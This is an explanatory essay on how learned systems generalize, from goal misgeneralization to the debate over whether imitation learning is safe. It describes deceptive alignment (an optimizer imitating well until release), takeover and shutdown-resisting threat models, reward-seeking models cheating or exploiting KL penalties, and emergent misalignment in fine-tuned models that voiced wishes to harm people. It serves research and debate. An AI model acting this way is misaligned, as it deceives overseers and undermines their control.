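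To test whether the network had learned about gravity, the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. For our solar system, the researchers supplied 1% of the true forces and had the network predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, although a network that already used forces to predict orbits should have needed few examples. A simple method given each planet's true position, velocity and mass did well with the same 1%.

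The researchers repeated the test on thousands of other solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's outputs. It found a different formula in each of five samples, and none was close to Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the program analyzed the outputs of a method that had access to the true state, it found Newton's law every time.

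A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the positions the network saw gave it little information about mass. To make the test fair, the researchers scaled the forces in our solar system so that mass dropped out, and in the larger test they supplied two true forces from every system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which noticeably affect each other's motion, and again got a formula that made no sense.

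The network could predict orbits without modeling gravity because the simulated planets didn't affect one another. Each planet followed an ellipse, so the network only had to extend the curve. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on records of the board game Othello. These networks nearly always predicted legal moves. When the researchers trained one of them further to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong. But the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one, so the network had kept track of the board about as well as its original training required.

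Serre and Pavlick cite the orbit network as a case of a model missing a simple rule that had generated all its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not have worked out the force.

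Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks ordinary coordinates and varied how many past positions each one could see. They then tried to recover two kinds of quantity from the networks' internal activity with a linear formula. An R² of 1 would be a perfect recovery:

| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | R² ≈ 0.999 | R² ≈ 0.9 |
| 100 | R² ≈ 0.9 | R² ≈ 0.998 |

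The network seemed to compute forces, as Newton did, when it had a short history, and to fit ellipses, as Kepler did, when it had a long one. The ellipse-fitting network predicted more accurately, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have rejected the one that had apparently learned the law behind the data.

As with Centaur and the brain scans, success with a linear formula is suggestive but not conclusive. A more direct test would be to give a planet a brief push halfway through its recorded orbit. A network that uses the last two positions should predict the new orbit almost at once, while one that fits a single ellipse to a hundred positions should make errors until its input no longer includes positions from before the push. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based networks would handle radically new situations better.

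### Braking because the brake light is on

An imitator that acts also has to deal with the consequences of its actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a network that learns to drive by behavioral cloning. Its camera shows the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so the light predicts the next action very well. A network that brakes only when the light is on will closely match the recordings, including ones it wasn't trained on. But on the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network never starts braking. If the dashboard were covered during training, the network would have to learn to brake for pedestrians.

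This is causal confusion, in which an imitator treats something that merely accompanies an action as its cause. To produce it, de Haan and colleagues let some networks see the demonstrator's previous action, for example as a small number in the corner of a video game screen. In the game Pong, these networks predicted new demonstrations better than networks without the number, but they scored fewer points when they played. The researchers also cite a driving experiment by another team, set in a realistic video game:

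| | Error on new recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without them | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

Extra information improved the predictions and made the driving worse. The slot-machine model that only repeated the last choice had the same weakness.

One could expose the mistake by switching the light on and off and watching whether the driver reacts. De Haan and colleagues automated a version of this test by training a network that could work with any subset of its inputs, trying different subsets in the task itself, and tracking which earned the most reward. On two simple control tasks, a few dozen attempts were enough to identify the true causes. Adding more demonstrations was much less reliable, and in some tasks it didn't work at all. However, the method needs live trials or an expert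 to consult, and consulting an expert didn't help with the video games. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) adds that the environments were simplified and that De Haan's team had planted the misleading clue themselves.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes causal confusion as a standing hazard of imitation learning, because no one has shown that a fix for one form works for another. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone controller learned to copy its last velocity command. When researchers withheld the command, the controller relied instead on the drone's measured velocity, which carries much the same information.

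Copying the past doesn't explain every such failure. *MOON* (2026) examines systems that navigate by following written instructions and tend to keep going after a wrong turn. Most of the harm from a long visual history remained when the researchers replaced that history with copies of the current view or with noise, so a long history was harmful even when it contained no information about the past.

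### How small errors compound

Some researchers attribute these failures to the more general problem that an imitator's mistakes take it into situations the demonstrations don't cover. Good drivers rarely drift onto the verge, so recordings of their driving seldom show how to get back.

Suppose a task takes T steps, and in familiar situations the imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake, and every step from then on is a bad one. A mistake at the first step then spoils T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is at most

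ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

The imitator's expected number of bad steps grows roughly in proportion to T²ε, where T is the number of steps in the task and ε is the chance of a mistake at each step. With one mistake in every thousand steps, a task of 100 steps could have about 5 bad steps, and a task of 200 steps about 20. If the imitator recovered immediately from every mistake, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

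Ross and Bagnell published this bound in 2010. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives it as a loss at most on the order of T²ε, and never more than about T. Ross and Bagnell also showed that behavioral cloning can't improve on the squared term in general, according to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021).

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a more encouraging result for imitators trained with log loss, the score that developers use to train language models. Adding up the log loss over a whole demonstration scores the entire run, so a low total limits how much the imitator's own runs can differ from the expert's. Longer tasks then don't necessarily require more demonstrations, provided that the set of policies the learner can choose from includes the expert's and doesn't grow with the length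 of the task. But the guarantee covers only runs that begin as the demonstrations did, so it doesn't apply if someone puts the imitator in a situation that the expert never faced.

The problem can be worse for robots that make continuous movements. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that their errors can grow exponentially. An error that grows by 10% at each step is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. Two remedies are to have the robot commit to several actions at a time and to disturb the expert during demonstrations so that the demonstrations include recoveries.

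Liu and colleagues had the same problem with their orbits. When a network trained on ordinary coordinates had to continue from its own predictions, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding small random errors to the past positions during training made the predictions much more stable.

An imitator that brakes for the same reasons as a person has some protection against compounding errors that one relying on the brake light lacks, because those reasons still apply after a mistake. But the second imitator's failure to brake is only a breakdown, like the planet's fall into the sun.

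### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard examples of goal misgeneralization come from reinforcement learning. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

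The researchers then looked for what the agent was pursuing instead. One part of its network chose actions and another estimated future reward. The estimate was high at the end of the level with or without a coin, and it peaked just before the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

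Running right may not be an internal goal, because a rule such as "move right and jump over whatever is in the way" would produce the same runs without representing any outcome. Langosco and colleagues found better evidence of a goal in a second experiment, where they trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Every maze required a different route, so the agent was adapting its moves to reach the same place. The evidence would be stronger if they had also changed the value of the corner to see whether the agent would stop going there.

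An agent can also learn to pursue something that was useful only as a means. In a third game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, which each required a key. Keys were scarce in training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to follow a partner. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it wasn't told, earning a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and following this partner worked very well. The researchers then gave it a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following and collecting penalties, although it could observe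 its own rewards, and it did far worse than an agent moving at random.

For comparison, the researchers turned the original agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. This breakdown lost much less reward, because an agent that does nothing collects no penalties. Shah and colleagues count the guide-follower as a case of goal misgeneralization without claiming that it represents a goal internally. Their definition requires only that the agent's behavior fit some unintended goal and that the agent could easily be retrained to pursue the intended one.

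### What varied training changed

Every CoinRun level had a different layout, which taught the agent to handle obstacles but not to seek the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that misgeneralization fell sharply when the coin was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to find them anywhere. The maze agent was harder to correct, and kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area around it.

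Researchers have more recently tried to find the informative levels automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares ways of choosing training mazes for an agent that could learn to seek either the cheese or the corner. When the researchers mixed in mazes with the cheese a limited distance from the corner and sampled at random, the agent did badly in tests where the cheese could be anywhere. Other methods favored mazes with high regret, where the agent earned much less than it could have. An agent that heads for the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so these methods showed it such mazes more often, which in some cases corrected its goal.

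All these agents learned from rewards, so the results apply only partly to imitation. The same ambiguity would arise if people played CoinRun with the coin always at the end, because recordings of their games would fit a player who wants the coin and a player who runs right equally well. But a cloned player may lack the agents' skill. It sees only the situations people got into, whereas an agent that learns from rewards practices in the situations its own mistakes create, so the cloned player is more likely to play badly when the coin moves. Training on rewards also reinforces any strategy that earns reward, including finding new routes to an outcome, while imitation encourages finding new routes only to the extent that it helps to match what people did.

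Shah and colleagues give one constructed example that starts from a person's choices. An assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past bookings by looking for weights on price, number of stops and night travel that would explain them. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3. In this case, the assistant settles on 1, −5 and 2:

| Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| price 7, nonstop, night (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
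| price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights lead to the same choice for this flight and for the other booking in the training data. If the next choice is between two nonstop flights, a day flight priced at 3 and a night flight priced at 9, Alice would take the day flight, but the assistant scores them at 3 and 11 and books the night flight. The assistant's goal is alien in the full sense, but like the assistant that cleared snow from the left path, it infers a reward and maximizes it rather than purely imitating.

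### Looking inside a small network

All these behavioral tests depended on someone thinking to move the coin or mislead the agent. Reading the mechanism directly from the network might avoid this. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether doing so would give a single answer. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check that A or B is 1 but not both, and another is to check for A without B or B without A. The network had two inner layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively.

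The researchers first searched the network for circuits, parts that give the right answers on their own, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, such as "A or B", that matched its activity. They found an average of about 536 ways per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations in all.

The researchers also tried starting from a procedure and searching for neurons that carried out its steps. To test a match, they replaced the activity of those neurons and checked whether the output changed as the procedure predicted. They tried two procedures and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure. So even with this causal test, they couldn't determine which procedure the network used.

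The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the inner layers went from two neurons each to five, the median number found by the circuit method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. Large networks are trained on many tasks, so they may also have fewer explanations, but the researchers couldn't search a large network exhaustively.

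The researchers could run the network on all four combinations of inputs, so they knew its behavior completely, but they couldn't find a unique simpler description of how it worked. This was partly because the tests were lenient. A circuit that can do the task alone is not necessarily the one that does it in the complete network, and with so few inputs, different logical steps can easily look the same. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

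Research on language models has found similar ambiguity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, changing the inputs but not the task produced different circuits that did the same job, which would make the ambiguity fairly harmless. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and got circuits that were not interchangeable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were consistent across inputs but largely the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied from one input to the next. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative groups of neurons that could produce the same answer were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it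 was high.

Inspection can still be useful without a unique explanation. To learn whether a driving system brakes for the light or for the pedestrian, a researcher can change one and leave the other alone, without knowing which of thousands of circuits is responsible. Discovering an influence that no one suspected is harder. Liu and colleagues, who searched for forces and ellipses, say their method requires researchers to know in advance what to look for.

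## The dispute over whether imitating people is safe

Researchers could move the coin to find out what the CoinRun agent was pursuing. No one can safely run that kind of test on an imitator powerful enough to threaten humanity, so the dispute over such systems rests mostly on arguments about what training would produce. Many of these arguments concern pure imitators, which, unlike commercial chatbots, learn only to predict what people do or write.

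### A planner copied with a mistake

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that a flexible model that favors simple explanations and imitates human decisions well should learn something close to the process behind them, which includes planning. Krueger thinks the model probably won't learn that process exactly, so it might plan for a goal that people don't share. Such a planner would probably adopt instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any aim.

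In Krueger's example, a person has a limited planning horizon, and the imitator learns to plan without that limit. Suppose a manager counts only the returns from the next 12 months. A project that costs 10 and returns 1 a month is worth 2, so the manager approves it. An imitator that counts 20 years of returns values the same project at 230 and also approves it. Both reject a project that costs 10 and returns nothing. But if a project costs 100 and returns 1 a month, the manager expects a loss of 88 and rejects it, while the imitator calculates a gain of 140 and approves it.

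If the training data contain only the two cheap projects, nothing corrects the imitator. Once the data include expensive projects, each refusal that the imitator gave a 1% probability adds 4.6 to its log loss. People often turn down slow investments, so varied data would probably fix a wrong horizon. Krueger also mentions a person whose utility is bounded, meaning that beyond some point more of a good thing adds almost nothing. An imitator that missed this limit would be harder to correct, because the limit may lie far above anything the people in the data were offered.

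The claim that a good imitator must contain a planner is also open to doubt. The latent-state agent in the two-step task did not look ahead, but it chose much as a planner would, and the orbit network predicted the motion of planets without using Newton's law. An imitator might likewise reproduce a narrow range of decisions without planning. A general method of planning becomes more useful as the decisions become more varied, since an imitator without one would need a separate habit for every case. Researchers could test this by training networks on simulated planners with a known horizon, then offering the networks choices whose payoffs lie beyond it.

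Krueger was very unsure how much the problem matters. The imitator's mistakes might be harmless, and developers might be able to use models that can't easily plan.

### The case for safety

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, and one that took control and then let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation. They then reconstruct six arguments for the opposite conclusion and try to show where each one fails.

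As Cohen and Hutter present Krueger's argument, "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". An imitator might therefore model some human actions as optimal, and later take over the world to make sure of achieving X. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever acted optimally in that sense, so the data would contradict that model. Even if every action in a few contexts happened to look optimal, the imitator has to fit the whole dataset. A model that copied people in most contexts and planned perfectly in a few would be more complicated than one that copied people throughout.

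This is a good reply to the worry about an imitator that jumps from human planning to perfect planning, but in Krueger's own example the imitator only has to lack a limit. For near misses like this, Cohen and Hutter say that training will probably make a small change to the model if the change would explain the data better. That argument works for the manager's expensive projects, but not when the data contain no choice that reveals the mistake.

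### Copying a planner or planning to copy

An imitator of a chess player might look for winning moves because the player does. It has copied the player's aim and planning, and if it copied either badly, its moves will be wrong wherever the error matters. Another imitator might have its own aim and make human-like moves because they serve that aim, much as a spy might do an office job well. This imitator could match the player perfectly for years and then stop when matching no longer served its aim.

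Researchers can find errors in a copied planner by testing the imitator in situations that are rare in its training data. But ordinary tests may not reveal a spy, because good imitation is part of its plan. Researchers would have to change what imitation achieves, as outcome devaluation changes the value of pressing a lever, or look for the spy's aim inside the network.

Researchers can also test how much of a language model's ability comes from copying the steps of human reasoning. They could have it predict the last line of a news story directly, then compare that with its prediction after writing out how a person would reason about the ending. If it does much better with the written reasoning, much of its ability probably comes from copying those steps. But writing also gives the model more computation, which could explain some of the improvement.

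### Whether prediction needs a goal

Yudkowsky has argued since *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that even a system that only answers questions must have goals. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI*, the argument there is that very few of the things such a system could believe are correct, so something must select the correct ones, and that selection is a process with a goal.

Cohen and Hutter describe how this could lead to disaster. Predicting very well requires deciding what to attend to and think about. Some part of the predictor makes these decisions in order to predict accurately. Most goals are easier to reach with control over humanity and its resources, so that part would try to take control.

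They answer that accurate prediction is a short-term goal, and that the part directing attention would have no basis for modeling its choices as affecting the outside world. That part needs some model of what its choices do, but in all its experience they have affected only the current calculation, which ends when it produces the prediction. A model in which those choices also affect the outside world, perhaps by making the hardware malfunction, would need an extra link that the part has never observed.

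Cohen and Hutter argue that a predictor of human text would need more than a model of how the Earth works to compare actions it hasn't taken. It would also have to represent how each action would change one particular computer. They claim that this makes the model much more complicated, even if a good predictor already contains a lot of information about computers, but they don't measure how much. If a network already has a detailed picture of AI systems, the extra link might add little complexity. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simplicity, the conclusion depends on description lengths that nobody has calculated.

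Yudkowsky later argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text is often harder than writing it. A person can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but anyone predicting that text has to factor the product. A predictor also has to work out which mistakes a writer will make, which the writer doesn't have to do. Because the task is different from being human and harder, Yudkowsky would be surprised if language models ended up thinking as people do. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, compares the model to an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar without having to be drunk herself.

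But we can't infer much about what a real system learns from what a perfect score would require. A model that can't factor large numbers incurs a log loss of about 2.3 on each digit of the first prime, and training won't reduce that loss if no small change to the model helps. When people's mistakes are systematic, the easiest way to predict them may be to copy the process that produces them. The actress also had wants of her own before she entered the bar. A network starts from random numbers, so the analogy assumes what is in dispute, that training produces an imitator with wants of its own. A network could also think in a completely inhuman way without having any goals.

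Yudkowsky also argued in 2023 that a system that can simulate people planning how to reach their goals must itself contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but say that the ability isn't enough for a takeover. A planning routine takes in a goal, a set of available actions and a description of their effects, and returns a plan. If the plan is to order computer parts by email, nothing happens until something sends the emails. This is a fair answer to the idea that the routine would escape by itself. It is less reassuring when developers connect an imitator to a real email account, because a plan copied with a mistake would then be carried out.

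### An optimizer that imitates until release

Training searches through possible programs for one that scores well. The program it finds may itself search for actions that score well on an objective represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues named such a program a mesa-optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). A mesa-optimizer's objective can differ from the one used in training, as in goal misgeneralization.

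In the most worrying version, deceptive alignment, the learned optimizer has a long-term goal and predicts that training will alter its parameters if it imitates badly. It therefore imitates well until developers release the system, then pursues its goal. Its training record looks exactly like an honest imitator's. Cohen and Hutter note that Hubinger and colleagues used examples from reinforcement learning and said only that deceptive alignment might happen.

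Cohen and Hutter doubt that an imitator would develop the necessary beliefs. Training favors a component only for its effect on the current prediction, so the component does not need to represent a world that continues after its parameters next change, or to represent itself as surviving that change.

They also doubt that the optimizer could protect itself from being trained away. Some part of the network has to calculate what a person would do, and during training the scheming part only approves the result, which a fixed "yes" would do just as well. Training should therefore tend to replace the scheming part with a fixed "yes" or put its parameters to better use, just as a network that can name artists from audio clips would lose that skill if developers kept training it only on images.

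How quickly this happens depends on the network. Suppose the approval passes through a common kind of gate, which turns a number z into an output g between 0 and 1:

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A small change in z changes g in proportion to g(1 − g). That product is 0.25 when z is 0, but only about 0.000045 when z is 10, so a gate set firmly to "yes" would largely shield the scheming part from training. However, developers often shrink all parameters slightly at each training step, which would gradually weaken any part that doesn't help. Cohen and Hutter consider this reply inconclusive because it depends on how future systems are designed. Researchers can gather evidence by planting such a component in a network and seeing whether further training on human data removes it.

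Two of the six arguments are more exotic. Christiano suggested in 2016 that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data so that they can later insert a harmful error. Cohen and Hutter reply that this hypothesis has to include both the beings and their way of picking out our world from many others, so a theory that picks out our world directly is simpler. Branwen wrote a story in 2022 in which an AI comes to see itself as a superintelligence in the middle of a takeover and acts like one. Cohen and Hutter point out that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation of one wouldn't produce a plan that works. An AI acting out an incompetent takeover could still do harm short of extinction, for example if it had access to real bank accounts.

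### What the defense assumes

Cohen and Hutter's basic argument holds only if the imitator resembles people in the situations where it acts, but its training score measures that resemblance only in the situations in the data. No one in the data has been in a position to take over the world, so the data don't show what people would do with that chance. A company that ran thousands of fast copies of an imitator might put it in a position that no person has ever occupied. It is still reasonable to think that few people would choose human extinction, but less reasonable to think that few would seize power, so the argument gives weaker grounds for expecting that an imitator will not seize power.

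An imitator needs less trust if it can ask the demonstrator for help. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) studied an imitator that keeps a set of plausible theories about how the demonstrator behaves. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these theories assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. For example, suppose one theory gives "brake" 70% and "continue" 30%, and the only other theory gives each 50%. The imitator then brakes with probability 50%, continues with probability 30% and asks with probability 20%. It asks less often as it learns.

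They proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge is limited. This result covers events that no one listed in advance, and it deals with the compounding errors that affect behavioral cloning. But it requires that the demonstrator's actual behavior be among the theories the imitator considers, and that a person be available to answer the imitator's questions. A chatbot that simply produces its next word does not have this safeguard.

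The defense also applies only to imitation. Many developers start from an imitator, train it on rewards, and penalize it for straying too far from the original, as measured by the KL divergence. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed that this penalty can fail when the original is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person. In an unfamiliar situation, such a predictor can't rule out that the person would do something strange. If the person would take a harmful action one time in a billion, the penalty for always taking it should be 20.7. If the predictor instead assigns the action a 1% probability because the situation is unfamiliar, the penalty is only 4.6. A system seeking reward can therefore benefit from steering into unfamiliar situations, where the penalty for bad behavior is smaller.

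### How far imitation can go

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who expects future AI to learn more like brains do, largely accepts that pure imitation is safe but finds little comfort in this. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) emphasizes how odd a language model's first stage of training is. When the model sees that the next letter is "a", it becomes more likely to write "a" itself. By contrast, a person who watches someone join a queue may learn what happens in queues, but joins only if they want to. Because a language model turns what it observes directly into what it does, it also picks up the kindness in human text, which usually doesn't hide a scheme.

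Byrnes estimates that about 99% of a language model's competence comes from imitation, and gives an example with made-up numbers. An untrained model has a 10^−50 probability of writing a certain difficult proof. Imitation raises this to 0.1%, training on human preferences raises it to 1%, and training on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. Imitation therefore accounts for about 156 of the 164 doublings in probability, or 95%. But that count includes learning to write sentences at all, while a mathematician would care mostly about the later rise from 0.1% to 30%. Byrnes also says the estimate might stop holding if developers greatly expand training on rewards.

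Byrnes worries about what that training selects. Suppose that imitation produces behavior that is 60% reliably kind, 6% kind only until there is something to gain from betrayal, and 34% rude or incoherent. Rewarding kindness removes the rude and incoherent behavior, leaving 91% reliably kind and 9% conditionally kind. The ratio is still ten to one because the two kinds look the same to whoever gives the rewards. Rewarding success at difficult tasks may then favor whatever succeeds, including cheating. One could test this by comparing versions of the same model before and after each stage of training, in situations where cheating would help and seems to go unnoticed.

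Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that the safety of imitation will not carry over to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If language models keep relying mainly on imitation, they will never get far beyond what people already know, and developers will eventually build something else. If someone takes them much further, it will be by having them choose actions for their results, which Byrnes expects to make them ruthless unless researchers find new ways to prevent it.

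The first half of this dilemma depends on the claim that an imitator can't learn how to keep learning, which Byrnes defends in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. Working on a problem for months changes a person's brain, but a language model normally keeps its parameters fixed during use and has to rely on the text it is given. Byrnes proposes removing everything related to linear algebra from a model's training data, then giving the trained model linear algebra textbooks, and predicts that it would fail to build on them because every sentence depends on other ideas the model never learned.

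Readers replied that a model can write notes to itself, each of which gives it another round of computation. Byrnes thinks the model would find the notes as unintelligible as the textbooks. Others said the obstacle is the design of today's networks, since a perfect imitator of people would also learn as people do. Byrnes's prediction is easier to test than most claims in this debate, though the test would be expensive, and Byrnes said nobody had run it. Discoveries by commercial models can't settle whether the prediction is right, because those models were also trained on rewards.

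Cohen and Hutter agree with Byrnes more than their title suggests. They consider long-term planning agents a serious danger and want regulators to restrict these agents without burdening imitators. They differ from Byrnes mainly over how useful it is to know that pure imitation is safe, which depends on how much people can achieve with pure imitators alone.

### Whether strange motives must be fatal

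In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares make a broader argument that also covers training on rewards. They say current methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce good scores in training. The world such a system would most like to create would be worthless to people, they argue, and a superintelligent system could create it.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who reviewed the argument shortly before joining Anthropic, questions whether the drives would be so strange. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar and sex instead of a desire to spread their genes. But evolution could not have given people that desire directly, because they had no concept of genes until recently. A language model learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean very early in its training, so these concepts could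 shape its motives. A model can still know a concept without caring about it, and Carlsmith accepts that the motives of current systems may turn out to be quite alien.

Carlsmith's main objection is that strange motives need not be disastrous. Even a small flaw in an AI's preferences could be disastrous if the AI is going to reshape the whole future according to them, but Carlsmith would rather build systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. What matters then is whether a system rejects certain actions, such as deceiving its users or resisting shutdown, and it can do so for reasons that no human would share. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would, such as when someone alters a picture to fool them, yet they can be reliable enough to use.

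An alien goal may be compatible with safe behavior, but Carlsmith grants two serious difficulties. A system that refuses some forbidden actions but still wants a long-term outcome may look for the nearest route to it that its refusals don't cover. And the stranger the system's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how they will apply in a new situation. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives to refuse power.

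Both sides cite the behavior of existing models, and Carlsmith complains that pessimists count only the bad cases. Suppose that an alarming incident has a 60% chance of happening within a year if the models' motives are dangerous and a 20% chance if they aren't. An incident should then triple the odds that the motives are dangerous, and a year without one should halve them. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a dangerous system would behave well until it had a real chance to win, so good behavior before then would be only weak evidence of safe motives. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) titled their reply to the book *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

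The charge applies best to the final step, since no one can test the prediction of a takeover before one happens. Earlier steps are easier to check. If current training produces strange drives, models should behave more oddly as situations become less like their training data, and their odd behaviors should together look like the pursuit of some goal. If Carlsmith's hopes are justified, models should still refuse to deceive people or to resist shutdown in those situations, even when their other behavior becomes strange.

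## What language models trained on human text carry into new situations

Researchers can already test some of these predictions by training a language model on something narrow and examining how it behaves in other situations. The conclusions they can draw about imitation depend on how developers made the model.

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token. The result is called a base model, and it can already serve as a crude assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early method in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before a user's request and let the model continue the transcript. Post-training is the later training on example responses and rewards.

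The example responses may come from another language model, so copying them isn't always imitation of people. Many of the best-known experiments start from finished assistants, so they show how further imitation affects a system already trained with rewards.

### Insecure code

In 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer programming requests with code that contained security holes. The models learned to do this, but according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they also gave toxic and harmful replies to ordinary questions. Some replies expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The effect, which Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in an open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

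Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and fine-tuning on the same insecure code mostly didn't either when the request presented it as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the insecure-code text is nearly identical with and without the security-course request and only the implied intent differs, so the code alone can't be responsible.

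Models also generalize from narrow training in odder ways. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then said that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s.

The snack experiment had the same structure. "Write insecure code" and "be the sort of assistant that harms its user" both fit the training examples, and training produced something closer to the second. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. They could also use the activity a question produced in the model before fine-tuning to predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it. So the outcome depended partly on what the model already contained.

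*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this by changing models' internal activity. One can picture that activity at any moment as a point in a space with many dimensions. The researchers found a small set of directions in this space, present before fine-tuning, that were shared by four unrelated kinds of harmful data. Removing activity along these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding such activity to a model that had not been fine-tuned this way raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

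*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports a similar result in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature by hand could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. But fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably produce misalignment, while synthetic questions and answers with the same content did. The effect seems to depend on whether the model is trained on text about bad behavior or on examples of bad behavior in the assistant's role.

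These rates count harmful answers, so they can't show on their own that a model has an internal goal. A model that has only learned to talk like a villain could score as badly as one that represents harm as an outcome and would look for ways to cause it.

### Traits hidden in numbers

A human reader can see the intent behind insecure code, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a reader cannot tell from the training data what the model will pick up. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers, then filter out anything that refers to cats. They fine-tune a "student", which starts as the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining samples. They then ask the student 50 questions, such as what its favorite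 animal is, and count how often it names cats.

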